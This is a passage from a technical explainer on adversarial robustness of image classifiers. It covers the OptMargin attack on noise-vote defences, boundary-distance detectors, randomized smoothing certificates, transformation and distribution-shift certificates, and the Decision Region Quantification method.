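| CW attack | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
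| OptMargin | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

With only 100 images, each figure could be off by several points, but the drops from 95% to 1% and from 71% to 5% are far larger than that. The smaller number of votes doesn't explain the drops either, since the same 100-point vote handled the basic CW attack well. The result was similar in a smaller experiment on ImageNet, where the vote classified 64% of images correctly after the CW attack, about the same as without an attack, but only 16% after OptMargin.

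OptMargin also needed smaller changes than Cao and Gong's experiments suggest. On CIFAR-10, its average change was 1.13 brightness steps, compared with 0.82 for the basic CW attack and 2.86 for a high-confidence version. On MNIST, its changes were visible and about twice as large as the basic attack's, but the original digits were still easy to read.

Adding the vote to an adversarially trained network did not stop OptMargin, under which accuracy was 10% on MNIST and 5% on CIFAR-10. In one case, the vote lowered an adversarially trained MNIST network's accuracy under a one-step attack from 94% to 54%. He et al. found that adversarial training had moved the boundary closer to clean MNIST images in random directions, which may explain the drop. On CIFAR-10, it had moved the boundary farther away. A network can become safer in the worst direction but less stable in typical ones, so a radius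 chosen for one network may not suit another.

Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) independently re-tested the defence in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples*. When the attacker was unaware of the defence, random noise raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet images from 10% to 79% under one CW attack, and from 1% to about 35% under a one-step attack. An attack adapted to the defence defeated it on a sample of 100 images, but needed more steps and larger changes. With a noise radius of 0.1, this attack took about 35 steps to raise the target label's average probability to 0.6, and with a radius of 0.2 it took about 100. Without random noise, it reached 0.8 in fewer than 20 steps.

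These radii are five and ten times the one that Cao and Gong used on CIFAR-10. Even at 0.1, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 69.7% to 64%, a loss that Cao and Gong's selection rule is meant to prevent. Sharad and colleagues also classified a single noisy copy instead of taking a vote. A vote probably wouldn't have made the defence effective, because voting makes the most common label even more likely to be returned. If 60% of noisy copies receive the attacker's label, a vote of 1,000 copies will return that label almost every time.

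### Looking farther from the input

To find out what the vote missed, He and colleagues measured a larger part of the region around each image. They moved away from the image in small steps along a random direction until the label changed, then recorded the distance and the new label. For CIFAR-10 they repeated this for 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, out of a possible 3,072. For MNIST they used all 784 dimensions and moved both ways along each, which gave 1,568 directions.

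Around images from the basic CW attack, the boundary with the original class was very close in nearly every direction. The vote depends on the boundary curving around the image in this way. Around OptMargin images, the boundary in a typical direction was farther away than the points that the vote samples, so many of those points received the same wrong label as the image.

The boundary was still closer to OptMargin images than to clean ones, but a vote over a small cube cannot detect this difference because it only counts labels inside the cube. If the wrong label fills most of the cube, it wins the vote, just as the correct label does for a clean image, even if the boundary lies just outside. A larger cube would include more distant points, but it would also include points with other labels around clean images and lower clean accuracy.

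The classes across the decision boundary also helped distinguish some adversarial images from clean ones. Around images from the basic CW attack, most directions led to a single neighbouring class, usually that of the original image. Clean images tended to border a wider mix of classes, although the difference was smaller on CIFAR-10. OptMargin images were much harder to tell from clean ones this way.

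### A detector trained on the measurements

On MNIST, no simple cutoff on the smallest or the median boundary distance separated clean images from OptMargin images. He and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to detect whether an image had been attacked. Its input was the sorted list of distances and the shares of directions that led to the most common neighbouring class, to the top two and to the top three. For MNIST, they trained it on 8,000 pairs of clean and attacked images and tested it on 2,000 more. For CIFAR-10, they had only 350 pairs for training and 100 for testing.

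In the table below, a false positive is a clean image that the detector flagged, and a false negative is an attacked image that it missed.

| Classifier | Attack used to train the detector | False positives | False negatives, CW | False negatives, OptMargin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, normal training | CW | 1.0% | 1.0% | 74.1% |
| MNIST, normal training | OptMargin | 9.6% | 0.6% | 7.2% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | CW | 2.6% | 2.0% | 39.8% |
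| MNIST, adversarial training | OptMargin | 10.3% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | CW | 5.3% | 3.2% | 56.8% |
| CIFAR-10, normal training | OptMargin | 8.4% | 7.4% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CW | 0.0% | 2.4% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | OptMargin | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% |

He and colleagues report that the detector distinguishes OptMargin images from clean ones with 90.4% accuracy. This figure is for the normally trained MNIST network and is based on the higher of the detector's two error rates, the 9.6% of clean images that it flagged. The same calculation gives 96.4% for the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. They compare these numbers with the vote's very low accuracy under OptMargin, but the vote has to find the correct label, while the detector only has to flag the image, which someone must still classify.

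The detector's accuracy also depended heavily on which attack it was trained on. When its training examples came only from the basic CW attack, it missed between 40% and 74% of OptMargin images. Training on OptMargin cut this to between 1% and 15%, but the detector then flagged more clean images on all four networks. It still missed few images from the basic CW attack, though on the normally trained CIFAR-10 network the share rose from 3.2% to 7.4%. Even a detector trained on one-step attacks detected them poorly in colour images. On CIFAR-10 it flagged 20% of clean images and missed about 33% of attacked ones, and in the small ImageNet experiment both error rates were around 40%. One-step attacks make larger changes and often leave the image farther from the boundary, where its surroundings look more like those of a clean image.

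A false-positive rate near 10% would be a problem in practice, where attacks are presumably rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 digits have been attacked. With the error rates behind the 90.4% figure, the detector would catch about 93 of them but also flag about 950 clean digits, so only about one in eleven flagged digits would have been attacked.

The measurements were also slow. He and colleagues needed up to about 70 seconds per image on a GeForce GTX 1080, a 2016 graphics card. The search along each direction stops at the boundary, so clean images, which are farther from it, took longer than images from the basic CW attack. Most of the computation would therefore go to inputs that nobody had attacked. Using fewer directions would be faster, and He and colleagues expect it to work as long as the sample still captures the spread of distances and neighbouring classes.

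OptMargin targets the vote. He and colleagues did not try to build an attack that also fools their detector, and they left open whether an attacker could create images whose surroundings are more like those of clean images. Later attacks on other detectors suggest this is possible. *Are Odds Really Odd?* (2019) describes "mimicry" examples that are nearly as stable under noise as clean images. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) defeated a detector that checks both stability under noise and distance to the boundary. The attack started with a confidently misclassified image, moved it gradually back towards the boundary, and often found a point along the way that passed both checks.

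## Randomized smoothing: a vote with a guarantee

Randomized smoothing replaces the cube in Cao and Gong's vote with Gaussian noise, and comes with a proof that no change to the input smaller than a calculated size can alter the result. Earlier papers had proved weaker guarantees. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, derived the version that most later work uses.

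### The theorem

The method starts from any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often when one adds random noise to the input:

g(x) = the label c with the largest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

Each coordinate of the noise η is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier g returns the label whose decision region is most likely to contain x + η.

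Let p_A be the probability of the most common label under this noise, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem guarantees that g keeps its label under every change to x with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because 90% of draws fall below 1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.64.

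The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so it applies to networks of any size or design. It guarantees only that the vote stays the same within the radius, and f itself may still change its label there. The vote can also be wrong, even when the radius is large.

### Why a half-space is the worst case

Suppose there are only two labels, A and B, and an attacker moves the input by δ, which moves the noise cloud by δ too. We know only that f assigns A to a share p_A of the original cloud, so we have to find the arrangement of regions for which this move would do the most damage.

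A worst-case classifier would place region B where the moved cloud is densest relative to the original one. That ratio rises steadily in the direction of δ, so the worst region B is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For the half-space to contain exactly 1 − p_A of the original cloud, its boundary must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. After the move, the probability of A is

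Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which equals R when p_B = 1 − p_A. In the example, the boundary is 0.64 from x. Moving 0.3 towards it lowers the probability of A from 0.90 to 0.75, and moving 0.64 lowers it to 0.50.

Any other arrangement leaves A with at least as much probability. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius can be guaranteed without more information about f, since the half-space classifier would change its label just beyond R. For a linear classifier with two classes, R is exactly the distance to the boundary, but a deep network's vote may be stable well beyond R.

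### Certification by sampling

As with the vote over a cube, the probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues do this in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the input and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive the candidate label.
3. Use the count to calculate a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high.
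4. If the bound is above one half, return the label with the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 4 uses one minus the lower bound as an upper bound on p_B. Step 2 needs new copies because counting the same ones again would inflate the estimate for a label that won the first sample by luck.

The radius depends heavily on the number of samples. With σ = 0.5, if 90,000 of 100,000 copies receive the candidate label, the lower bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If 90 of 100 do, the bound is only about 0.78 and the radius is 0.38. The number of copies also limits how large the radius can be, because the bound is 0.001^(1/n) even if all n copies agree. The maximum radius is therefore 3.8σ for 100,000 copies and 3.2σ for 10,000.

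Cohen and colleagues took 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Predicting a label without a radius requires far fewer noisy copies of the image, and took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. The prediction procedure abstains when the votes for the top two labels are too close to separate statistically. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions more frequent by moving an image towards a tie, even within the certified radius.

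Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the procedure labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r, counting abstentions as failures. Apart from the small chance of a false certificate, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the smoothed classifier's robust accuracy at that radius.

### Noise tolerance and the choice of σ

The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 pixel values, so noise with σ = 0.25 has a typical L2 length of about 97, nearly 200 times a certified radius of 0.5. A network trained only on clean photographs often mislabels such images, which lowers p_A or makes a wrong label win the vote. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images.

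A larger σ scales up the radius but also hides more of the image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 with a fixed pretrained model and 10,000 noisy copies per image. The table shows certified accuracy at each radius.

| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
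| 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 28.6% | 11.2% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 19.3% | 10.3% | 4.9% |

The zeros reflect the ceiling of 3.2σ, which is 0.8 for σ = 0.25 and 1.6 for σ = 0.5.

Sun and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. This would normally invalidate the proof, because an attack might change the chosen σ. They therefore used a second smoothed model to choose σ, certified that the choice stays the same for nearby images, and reported the smaller of the two radii. On ImageNet, their fine-tuned version certified 60.6% of images at radius 0.5, 48.0% at 1.0 and 17.0% at 2.0. But a fixed σ of 0.5 with an off-the-shelf model did better at every radius they list up to 1.5, certifying 64.4% at 0.5 and 52.4% at 1.0. Their method's advantage was that it could still certify some images at 2.0.

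### Certified accuracy since 2019

Much of the progress since 2019 has come from removing the noise before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) does this with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to estimate the noise in a picture. The method matches σ to a noise level of the diffusion model, removes the estimated noise in one step and passes the denoised image to an ordinary classifier. The theorem still applies because the denoiser and classifier together count as one base classifier.

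The denoiser makes errors, so the classifier receives images that differ from its training data. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025) fine-tunes the classifier on the hardest of these images, which are found by using a method like PGD to adjust the added noise so that the classifier's loss after denoising rises. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner et al., 2025) instead trains a single network, first to give similar internal representations to an image at neighbouring noise levels, and then to classify noisy images directly.

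The next table compares their ImageNet results with the original ones, with σ chosen to suit the radius.

| Method | Images tested | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 500 | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The highest figures are also the least certain, since a result of 74% on 100 images could easily be off by eight points. Still, Hedayatnia and colleagues beat the same pipeline with ordinary fine-tuning by between one and seven points at all six radii they tested, so some improvement is likely. The method of Lei and colleagues is also relatively fast, taking 1 minute 41 seconds per image with 100,000 copies. One diffusion-based competitor needed 52 minutes with 10,000 copies for a similar result at radius 0.5.

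Certified accuracy is still well below accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 0.5, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 62.8% of 500 images, while the leading RobustBench model has 84.97% accuracy under attack. These are different networks, so the gap does not show how many predictions on the uncertified images an attacker could change.

Two papers address the amount of computation that sampling requires. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates how noise passes through a locally linear approximation of the network, and reports higher certified accuracy in roughly a tenth of the time. The approximation adds a source of error that plain sampling does not have. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid noise by building networks whose output cannot change by more than the input does. The top class's lead in the scores then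 directly gives a certified radius, with no chance of a false certificate from unlucky sampling. Their networks have up to two billion parameters and improve on earlier networks of this type by up to eight points on ImageNet at radius 1.

### Why a small L2 ball leaves out fog and rotation

Natural changes that look minor can be large in L2 distance. Brightening every pixel value of an ImageNet photograph by one step out of 255 moves the image by about 1.5, which is outside a certified radius of 0.5 or 1.0. Rotation moves edges to different pixels and fog changes most of the image, so both usually move it much farther. The classifier may still label such images correctly, but the certificate provides no evidence either way.

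An L2 radius of 0.5 also gives modest protection against attacks that change every pixel. On ImageNet, it covers all L-infinity changes of up to about a third of a brightness step, while RobustBench's L-infinity budget is four steps.

### Smoothing over blur, brightness and rotation

*TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) applies smoothing to the transformation itself. To protect against blur, it blurs the input by random amounts, classifies each result and takes the most likely label. The proof works because two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one stronger blur, so an attacker's blur only shifts the distribution of the random blur, much as δ shifts the noise cloud. Brightness, contrast and translation with suitable padding also combine this way. The smoothing distribution has to suit the transformation. For blur, whose strength cannot be negative, an exponential distribution gave larger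 radii on average than a uniform or folded Gaussian one.

Rotation doesn't fit this scheme because interpolating pixel values introduces errors, so two rotations of 15 degrees do not give exactly the same image as one of 30. For rotation and scaling, Li and colleagues return to pixel noise. They rotate the image to many closely spaced angles and calculate an L2 radius around each result. If every radius is larger than the greatest possible distance to the images at the angles in between, they certify the label for the whole range.

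An ordinary network correctly classified 74.4% of the 500 ImageNet test images when the images were unaltered. The table compares certified accuracy with accuracy under the strongest attacks tried within each range.

| Change | Certified | Smoothed model, attacked | Ordinary model, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Gaussian blur, squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
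| Translation, up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30 degrees | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

Smoothing gave a large practical benefit for brightness and blur, and the certified accuracy was close to the accuracy under attack. It also provided a guarantee for rotation and scaling, but the smoothed model was hardly better than the ordinary one for rotation and 13 points worse for scaling. The pixel noise had lowered its accuracy on unaltered images to 46.2% in the rotation test and 50.8% in the scaling test. Certification is also slow, taking roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet image.

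*GSmooth* (2022) extends certification to more complex image transformations. Its results are similar to those of Li and colleagues for blur and translation, and slightly lower for rotation and scaling.

### Measured accuracy on corrupted images

Li and colleagues also tested smoothed models on CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C at the highest severity, without certificates. Both training and smoothing used a combination of blur, brightness, contrast and translation. The researchers compared these models with an ordinary model and one trained with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each image.

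| Test | Ordinary model | AugMix | Smoothed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, severity 5 | 53.9% | 65.6% | 67.4% |
| ImageNet-C, severity 5 | 18.3% | 25.7% | 21.9% |

Smoothed classifiers were therefore more accurate on corrupted images than ordinarily trained ones, but on ImageNet-C they were less accurate than a method designed to handle corruption. Li and colleagues describe the corruptions as unforeseen, although both benchmarks include forms of blur and brightness change. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the vote from that of training on altered images, which alone can improve accuracy under corruption.

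### Certificates for a whole distribution

Natural shift usually changes some images more than others, so a fixed limit on the change to each image describes it poorly. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) limits the average change instead, measured by the Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance the original inputs must move, with their labels unchanged, to produce the shifted distribution.

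Their model applies one random change to each input and classifies the result once, without a vote. With Gaussian noise and a Wasserstein distance of w, the guarantee is

accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − (2Φ(w/2σ) − 1)

To prove this, Kumar and colleagues pair each original input with its shifted version. Within a pair, the chance of a correct prediction can differ by at most the fraction of the two noise distributions that doesn't overlap, which is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1 for inputs a distance d apart. This fraction rises ever more slowly as d grows, so its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance. For example, if accuracy is 85% before the shift and w is half of σ, accuracy falls by at most 19.7 points and stays above 65%.

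The same formula covers an attacker with an average L2 budget, who may leave difficult images unchanged and change easy ones more. It also applies to changes in colour balance, with distance measured in the settings of the transformation instead of in pixels. Computing a certificate for the whole distribution took about 25 seconds with 100,000 samples, because each input needs only one sample.

On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues certified 87.9% accuracy under hue shifts of any size. Their model rotates the hues of each image by a random angle from the full circle, so an earlier hue shift doesn't change the distribution of images it classifies. They certified 87.1% under changes in the balance of red, green and blue by keeping one randomly chosen colour channel and rescaling it. Both methods guarantee accuracy by discarding the information that the shift would alter. For brightness and saturation,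 the guaranteed accuracy falls as the average shift grows.

These certificates concern average accuracy and do not identify which predictions are safe. A user also needs an upper limit on w for the new data. The distance between an original image and its shifted version is infinite if no setting of the chosen transformation can turn the first into the second, so even a small share of foggy photographs would make a colour-shift certificate useless. Kumar and colleagues leave weather, and other changes with no simple formula, to future work.

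## Decision Region Quantification: how the algorithm works

Decision Region Quantification (DRQ), a method by Schwinn and colleagues, compares labels by their stability, whereas a vote over random points estimates how much of an input's neighbourhood each label fills. For each label, DRQ runs one attack to find the point near the input where the classifier is most confident in that label, then a second to find how far this confidence drops close to that point. It returns the label whose confidence holds up best. DRQ works with any trained classifier that has gradients, needs no training data and handles one input at a time. In tests by Schwinn and colleagues, it raised accuracy under both natural and adversarial shift, mainly for adversarially trained networks.

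Schwinn and colleagues illustrate this with a simple classifier trained on two overlapping clusters of points in a plane. DRQ changes the label of a point in a small, isolated decision region from 2 to 1.

### The three steps

The first step, calibration, sets the search radius. This is the distance from the input x to the nearest point that the classifier confidently gives a different label:

ε_p = min { ‖x − x̃‖_p : F(x̃) ≠ F(x) and f(x̃) ≥ c }

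Here F is the label, f is the classifier's confidence in it, c is a confidence threshold, and p is the norm (L2 or L-infinity in the experiments). If c is very low, ε_p is the distance to the decision boundary. A higher c moves the search past the boundary to a point where the classifier is confident in the other label.

The second step, exploration, finds the strongest point for each label i within this radius:

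x̃_i = argmax { f(x̃) : ‖x̃ − x‖_p ≤ ε_p and F(x̃) = i }

If no point in the ball has label i, DRQ drops that label from the comparison.

The third step, quantification, searches a smaller ball around each x̃_i for the point where the classifier is least confident in label i. The radius of this ball is αε_p, where α is a fraction between 0 and 1 (and not the step size of PGD, which often has the same symbol). DRQ then returns the label with the highest worst-case confidence:

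F_DRQ(x) = argmax_i min { f_i(x̂) : ‖x̂ − x̃_i‖_p ≤ αε_p }

where f_i is the softmax output for label i.

Suppose a classifier labels a blurred photograph "dog" with 55% confidence. Exploration finds a nearby image that the classifier calls "dog" with 70% confidence, another that it calls "cat" with 90%, and none that it calls "truck". Around the strongest dog image, confidence in "dog" drops as low as 20%. Around the strongest cat image, confidence in "cat" never drops below 60%. DRQ therefore returns "cat", without using the original 55% in the final comparison.

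### Why the predicted label also needs exploration

The algorithm looks for a stronger point with the same label as x, even though the classifier has already labelled x. Measuring the predicted label's worst case around x itself would require one fewer attack, but Schwinn and colleagues found that an attacker can exploit this shortcut by changing the input's distance to another label's boundary.

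In one dimension, for example, suppose the confidence in class 1 is 0.5 + 0.1t near t = 0, so the boundary is at 0, and suppose the search radius is 1 and α is 0.5. An attacker has pushed a class 1 image to t = 0.2, where the classifier still labels it correctly with 52% confidence. With the shortcut, the lowest confidence in class 1 within 0.5 of the image is 47%, at t = −0.3. For class 0, the search can first move to t = −0.8, where confidence in class 0 is highest within the search radius, and the lowest confidence in class 0 within 0.5 of that point is 53%. The defence therefore chooses class 0, turning a correct prediction into an error. The same would happen to every class 1 image less than 0.5 from the boundary.

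When class 1 also goes through exploration, it moves to t = 1.2. Its worst case is then at t = 0.7, where its confidence is 57%, and it keeps the label.

In this example, full DRQ never changes a label, because both classes gain the same advantage from exploration and lose the same amount in quantification. The same is true of any linear classifier with two classes. DRQ can correct an error only if confidence changes differently on the two sides of the boundary, for example because the boundary curves around the input. The vote over a cube has a similar limitation.

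### Calibration with a minimum-norm attack

Finding the exact minimum or maximum in any of the three steps is impractical for a deep network, so Schwinn and colleagues use an attack for each. For calibration, they use the Fast Minimum-Norm (FMN) attack, which Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, designed to find the smallest change that alters a label. FMN keeps track of a change to the input and a limit on the size of that change, and it updates both in turn:

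1. Move the changed input along the gradient that reduces the original label's lead, meaning its score minus the highest other score. If the total change now exceeds the limit, project it back, and keep all pixel values in the valid range.
2. If the label has changed, lower the limit by a small percentage. If it has not, raise the limit.

Until FMN first changes the label, it sets the limit using a linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, much as DeepFool does. After that, it raises and lowers the limit by percentages that shrink towards zero. The changed input therefore crosses the boundary back and forth in smaller and smaller steps while moving along it towards a closer point. FMN returns the smallest successful change it found.

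Schwinn and colleagues modified the FMN attack so that the new label must also reach confidence c, and they use the size of the final change as ε_p. Pintor and colleagues point out that FMN finds only a local optimum, so ε_p may be larger than the true minimum.

For networks without adversarial training, Schwinn and colleagues set c to the classifier's confidence in its prediction for the original input. The classifier then has to become about as confident in another label as it was in that prediction. On one such CIFAR-10 network, the average radius hardly changed for values of c up to 0.5 but rose rapidly above 0.9, so the choice of c matters most for inputs that the classifier labels very confidently. On networks trained with neither adversarial examples nor extra data augmentation, the radius was orders of magnitude smaller than on adversarially trained ones, and DRQ made no considerable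 difference. They suspect that DRQ can only help networks that are already somewhat robust.

### A preset radius for adversarially trained networks

For adversarially trained networks, Schwinn and colleagues skip calibration and set the radius to twice the perturbation budget used in training. They chose this factor because, on one such CIFAR-10 network from Wong and colleagues, the average distance needed to change a label was about twice the training budget. This gives an L-infinity radius of 16/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 8/255 for ImageNet. The L2 radius for the CIFAR networks is 1.

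Classifiers assign more than one label within a radius of 16/255 of most CIFAR-10 images. Pintor and colleagues tested the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues and found a median L-infinity distance of 0.032 (about 8/255) to a point with any wrong label, and 0.055 (about 14/255) to a point with a particular wrong label. These distances are upper bounds, so exploration should usually have several labels to compare on a network like this.

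The preset radius is also twice the usual attack budget of 8/255. If an attacker changed an image within that budget, the original lies inside the exploration ball, so DRQ can in principle move back to it. But the ball also contains other points, including some deeper in the attacker's chosen region.

### Exploration and quantification with PGD

Both remaining steps use PGD. The exploration step runs a targeted attack toward each label i, lowering the cross-entropy loss −log f_i within the ball of radius ε_p around x.

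Quantification is an untargeted attack on x̃_i. It raises the same loss to lower the confidence, staying within a ball of radius αε_p around x̃_i. With α = 0.5 and a search radius of 16/255, this ball has a radius of 8/255, so DRQ can examine points up to 24/255 from the original input.

Schwinn and colleagues chose the number of PGD steps by testing DRQ on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images. When they held one of the two attacks at 20 steps and increased the steps of the other, accuracy rose and then levelled off at about 20 steps. They also fixed the starting point of every attack, which makes DRQ deterministic and therefore easier to test.

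### What the theory proves for two classes

Schwinn and colleagues analyse DRQ for a classifier with two classes, 0 and 1. Let u(x) be the confidence in class 1, so the classifier returns 1 if u(x) is at least 0.5. Within a radius ε of the input, exploration for class 0 looks for the point where u is lowest, and exploration for class 1 looks for the point where u is highest. The resulting points are x̃_0 and x̃_1, respectively.

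The quantification step runs the two searches in the opposite direction. It finds x̂_0, the point with the highest u within αε of x̃_0, and x̂_1, the point with the lowest u within αε of x̃_1. The worst-case confidence is 1 − u(x̂_0) for class 0 and u(x̂_1) for class 1. DRQ outputs u_DRQ(x) = u(x̂), where x̂ is whichever of x̂_0 and x̂_1 belongs to the class with the higher worst-case confidence.

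Proposition A.1 describes the effect of α. A larger α widens the second search, so the worst-case confidence of each class can only fall or stay the same. At α = 0 there is no second search, and each class has at least the confidence it had at x. At α = 1 each class has at most its confidence at x, because the ball around x̃_i is then large enough to contain x. These results hold for any shape of u.

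Schwinn and colleagues therefore considered α = 0.5 a natural choice to keep DRQ from being over- or underconfident, and preliminary experiments supported this value for both kinds of shift.

A second result concerns spurious dips. Suppose the right label is 1, but x lies at the bottom of a small dip where u falls below 0.5. Schwinn and colleagues assume that u is strongly convex within a distance of 2ε from x. This means that u curves upwards at least as fast as a bowl of steepness μ > 0:

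u(b) ≥ u(a) + ∇u(a) · (b − a) + μ‖b − a‖²

for any points a and b within that distance. (The usual definition has μ/2 in the last term, so the usual constant would be twice as large.) The proof then follows the two searches:

1. Exploration for class 0 stays at x, the lowest point of the bowl. Quantification then climbs to a distance of αε, where u is at least u(x) + μα²ε².
2. Exploration for class 1 ends on the surface of the search ball, at a distance of ε, because a bowl is highest at its edge. Quantification can move at most αε back towards x. It ends at least (1 − α)ε away, where u is at least u(x) + μ(1 − α)²ε².

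DRQ's output is one of these two values of u, so

u_DRQ(x) ≥ u(x) + με² · min(α², (1 − α)²)

At α = 0.5 the two terms are equal, and the bound has its highest value:

u_DRQ(x) ≥ u(x) + (μ/4)ε²

If the right-hand side is above 0.5, DRQ is certain to change the label from 0 to 1.

### Two dips, one of which DRQ removes

This example uses a single input dimension t, with the input at t = 0, a search radius of 1 and α = 0.5. The table shows how DRQ proceeds on two dips with the same curvature but different depths.

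| Quantity | u(t) = 0.48 + 0.12t² | u(t) = 0.45 + 0.12t² |
|---|---|---|
| u at the input, t = 0 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Exploration for class 0, lowest u, at t = 0 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Exploration for class 1, highest u, at t = 1 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Quantification for class 0, highest u within 0.5 of t = 0 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Quantification for class 1, lowest u within 0.5 of t = 1 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Worst-case confidence in class 0 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
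| Worst-case confidence in class 1 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| DRQ's label | 1 | 0 |

The ordinary classifier returns 0 for both dips. DRQ changes the label for the first dip, where its output is 0.51, but not for the second, where its output is 0.48. With μ = 0.12, the bound is 0.48 + 0.03 = 0.51 for the first dip and 0.45 + 0.03 = 0.48 for the second. The bound is exact here because both functions are perfect bowls.

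Whether DRQ changes the label depends on how wide the wrong region is compared with the search radius. Class 0 extends 0.41 to each side of the input in the first dip and 0.65 in the second. For an input at the centre of such a dip, DRQ with α = 0.5 changes the label if the region extends less than half the search radius to each side. A radius that is too small therefore leaves errors uncorrected, and one that is too large can remove correct regions.

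DRQ shrinks the second region but doesn't correct the input at its centre. For an input at t = 0.3, exploration for class 1 reaches t = 1.3, and the worst case near there is at t = 0.8, with a confidence of 0.527. Class 0 still has 0.52, so the label changes to 1. Repeating this for other inputs shows that the region labelled 0 now extends only 0.26 to each side.

The second dip also shows that the bound is a weak argument for α = 0.5. At α = 0, DRQ compares only the strongest points, which have a confidence of 0.55 for class 0 and 0.57 for class 1, and so it changes the label that α = 0.5 leaves alone. For an input at the centre of a perfect bowl, class 1's worst-case confidence exceeds class 0's by

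2u(x) − 1 + με²(α² + (1 − α)²)

which is smallest at α = 0.5. This setting therefore removes fewer dips of this shape than any other value of α. That may be an advantage if many small regions are correct, but the bound does not address this, so the better support for α = 0.5 is experimental.

### Inexact searches

The theory assumes that every search finds the true optimum, but PGD may stop short of it. Stopping early during exploration makes a label look weaker than it is, while stopping early during quantification makes it look more stable than it is. For example, if the search for class 0's worst case in the first dip got only as far as t = 0.25, class 0 would appear to keep a confidence of 0.5125, slightly more than class 1's 0.51, and DRQ would not correct the error.

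Experiments by Mądry and colleagues suggest that the confidence of the point found by exploration is more reliable than its location. Their many PGD restarts ended at similar losses, but the final points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the loss was lower on the line between them. These were attacks against the correct label, so the pattern may differ for DRQ's targeted searches. If it holds, two runs for the same label could find equally confident points that are far apart, and quantification could then measure different worst cases around them. Fixing the starting point makes the result repeatable but not more accurate.

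The most confident point is also not necessarily the most stable one. DRQ first finds a peak and then measures how far confidence drops around it, so it may choose a sharp peak over a slightly lower plateau where the label would have scored better. In a talk on the method, Schwinn and colleagues said that using stronger attacks within the algorithm could increase its robustness.

### Real networks have no smooth bowls

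The strong-convexity assumption, which requires the confidence to curve upwards in every direction, fails for standard ReLU networks. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) explains that such a network divides the input space into pieces on which its scores are linear, and that each decision region is a union of polyhedra. A CIFAR-10 network has ten scores and 3,072 input dimensions, so within each piece the scores, and therefore the confidence, are constant in some directions.

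DRQ can still work on such networks, because the bound's assumptions are stricter than necessary. Suppose the first dip is a long corridor in a plane, with u = 0.48 + 0.12t² at every point along its length. The function is flat along the corridor, so it is not strongly convex, but the searches give the same values as before and DRQ still returns label 1.

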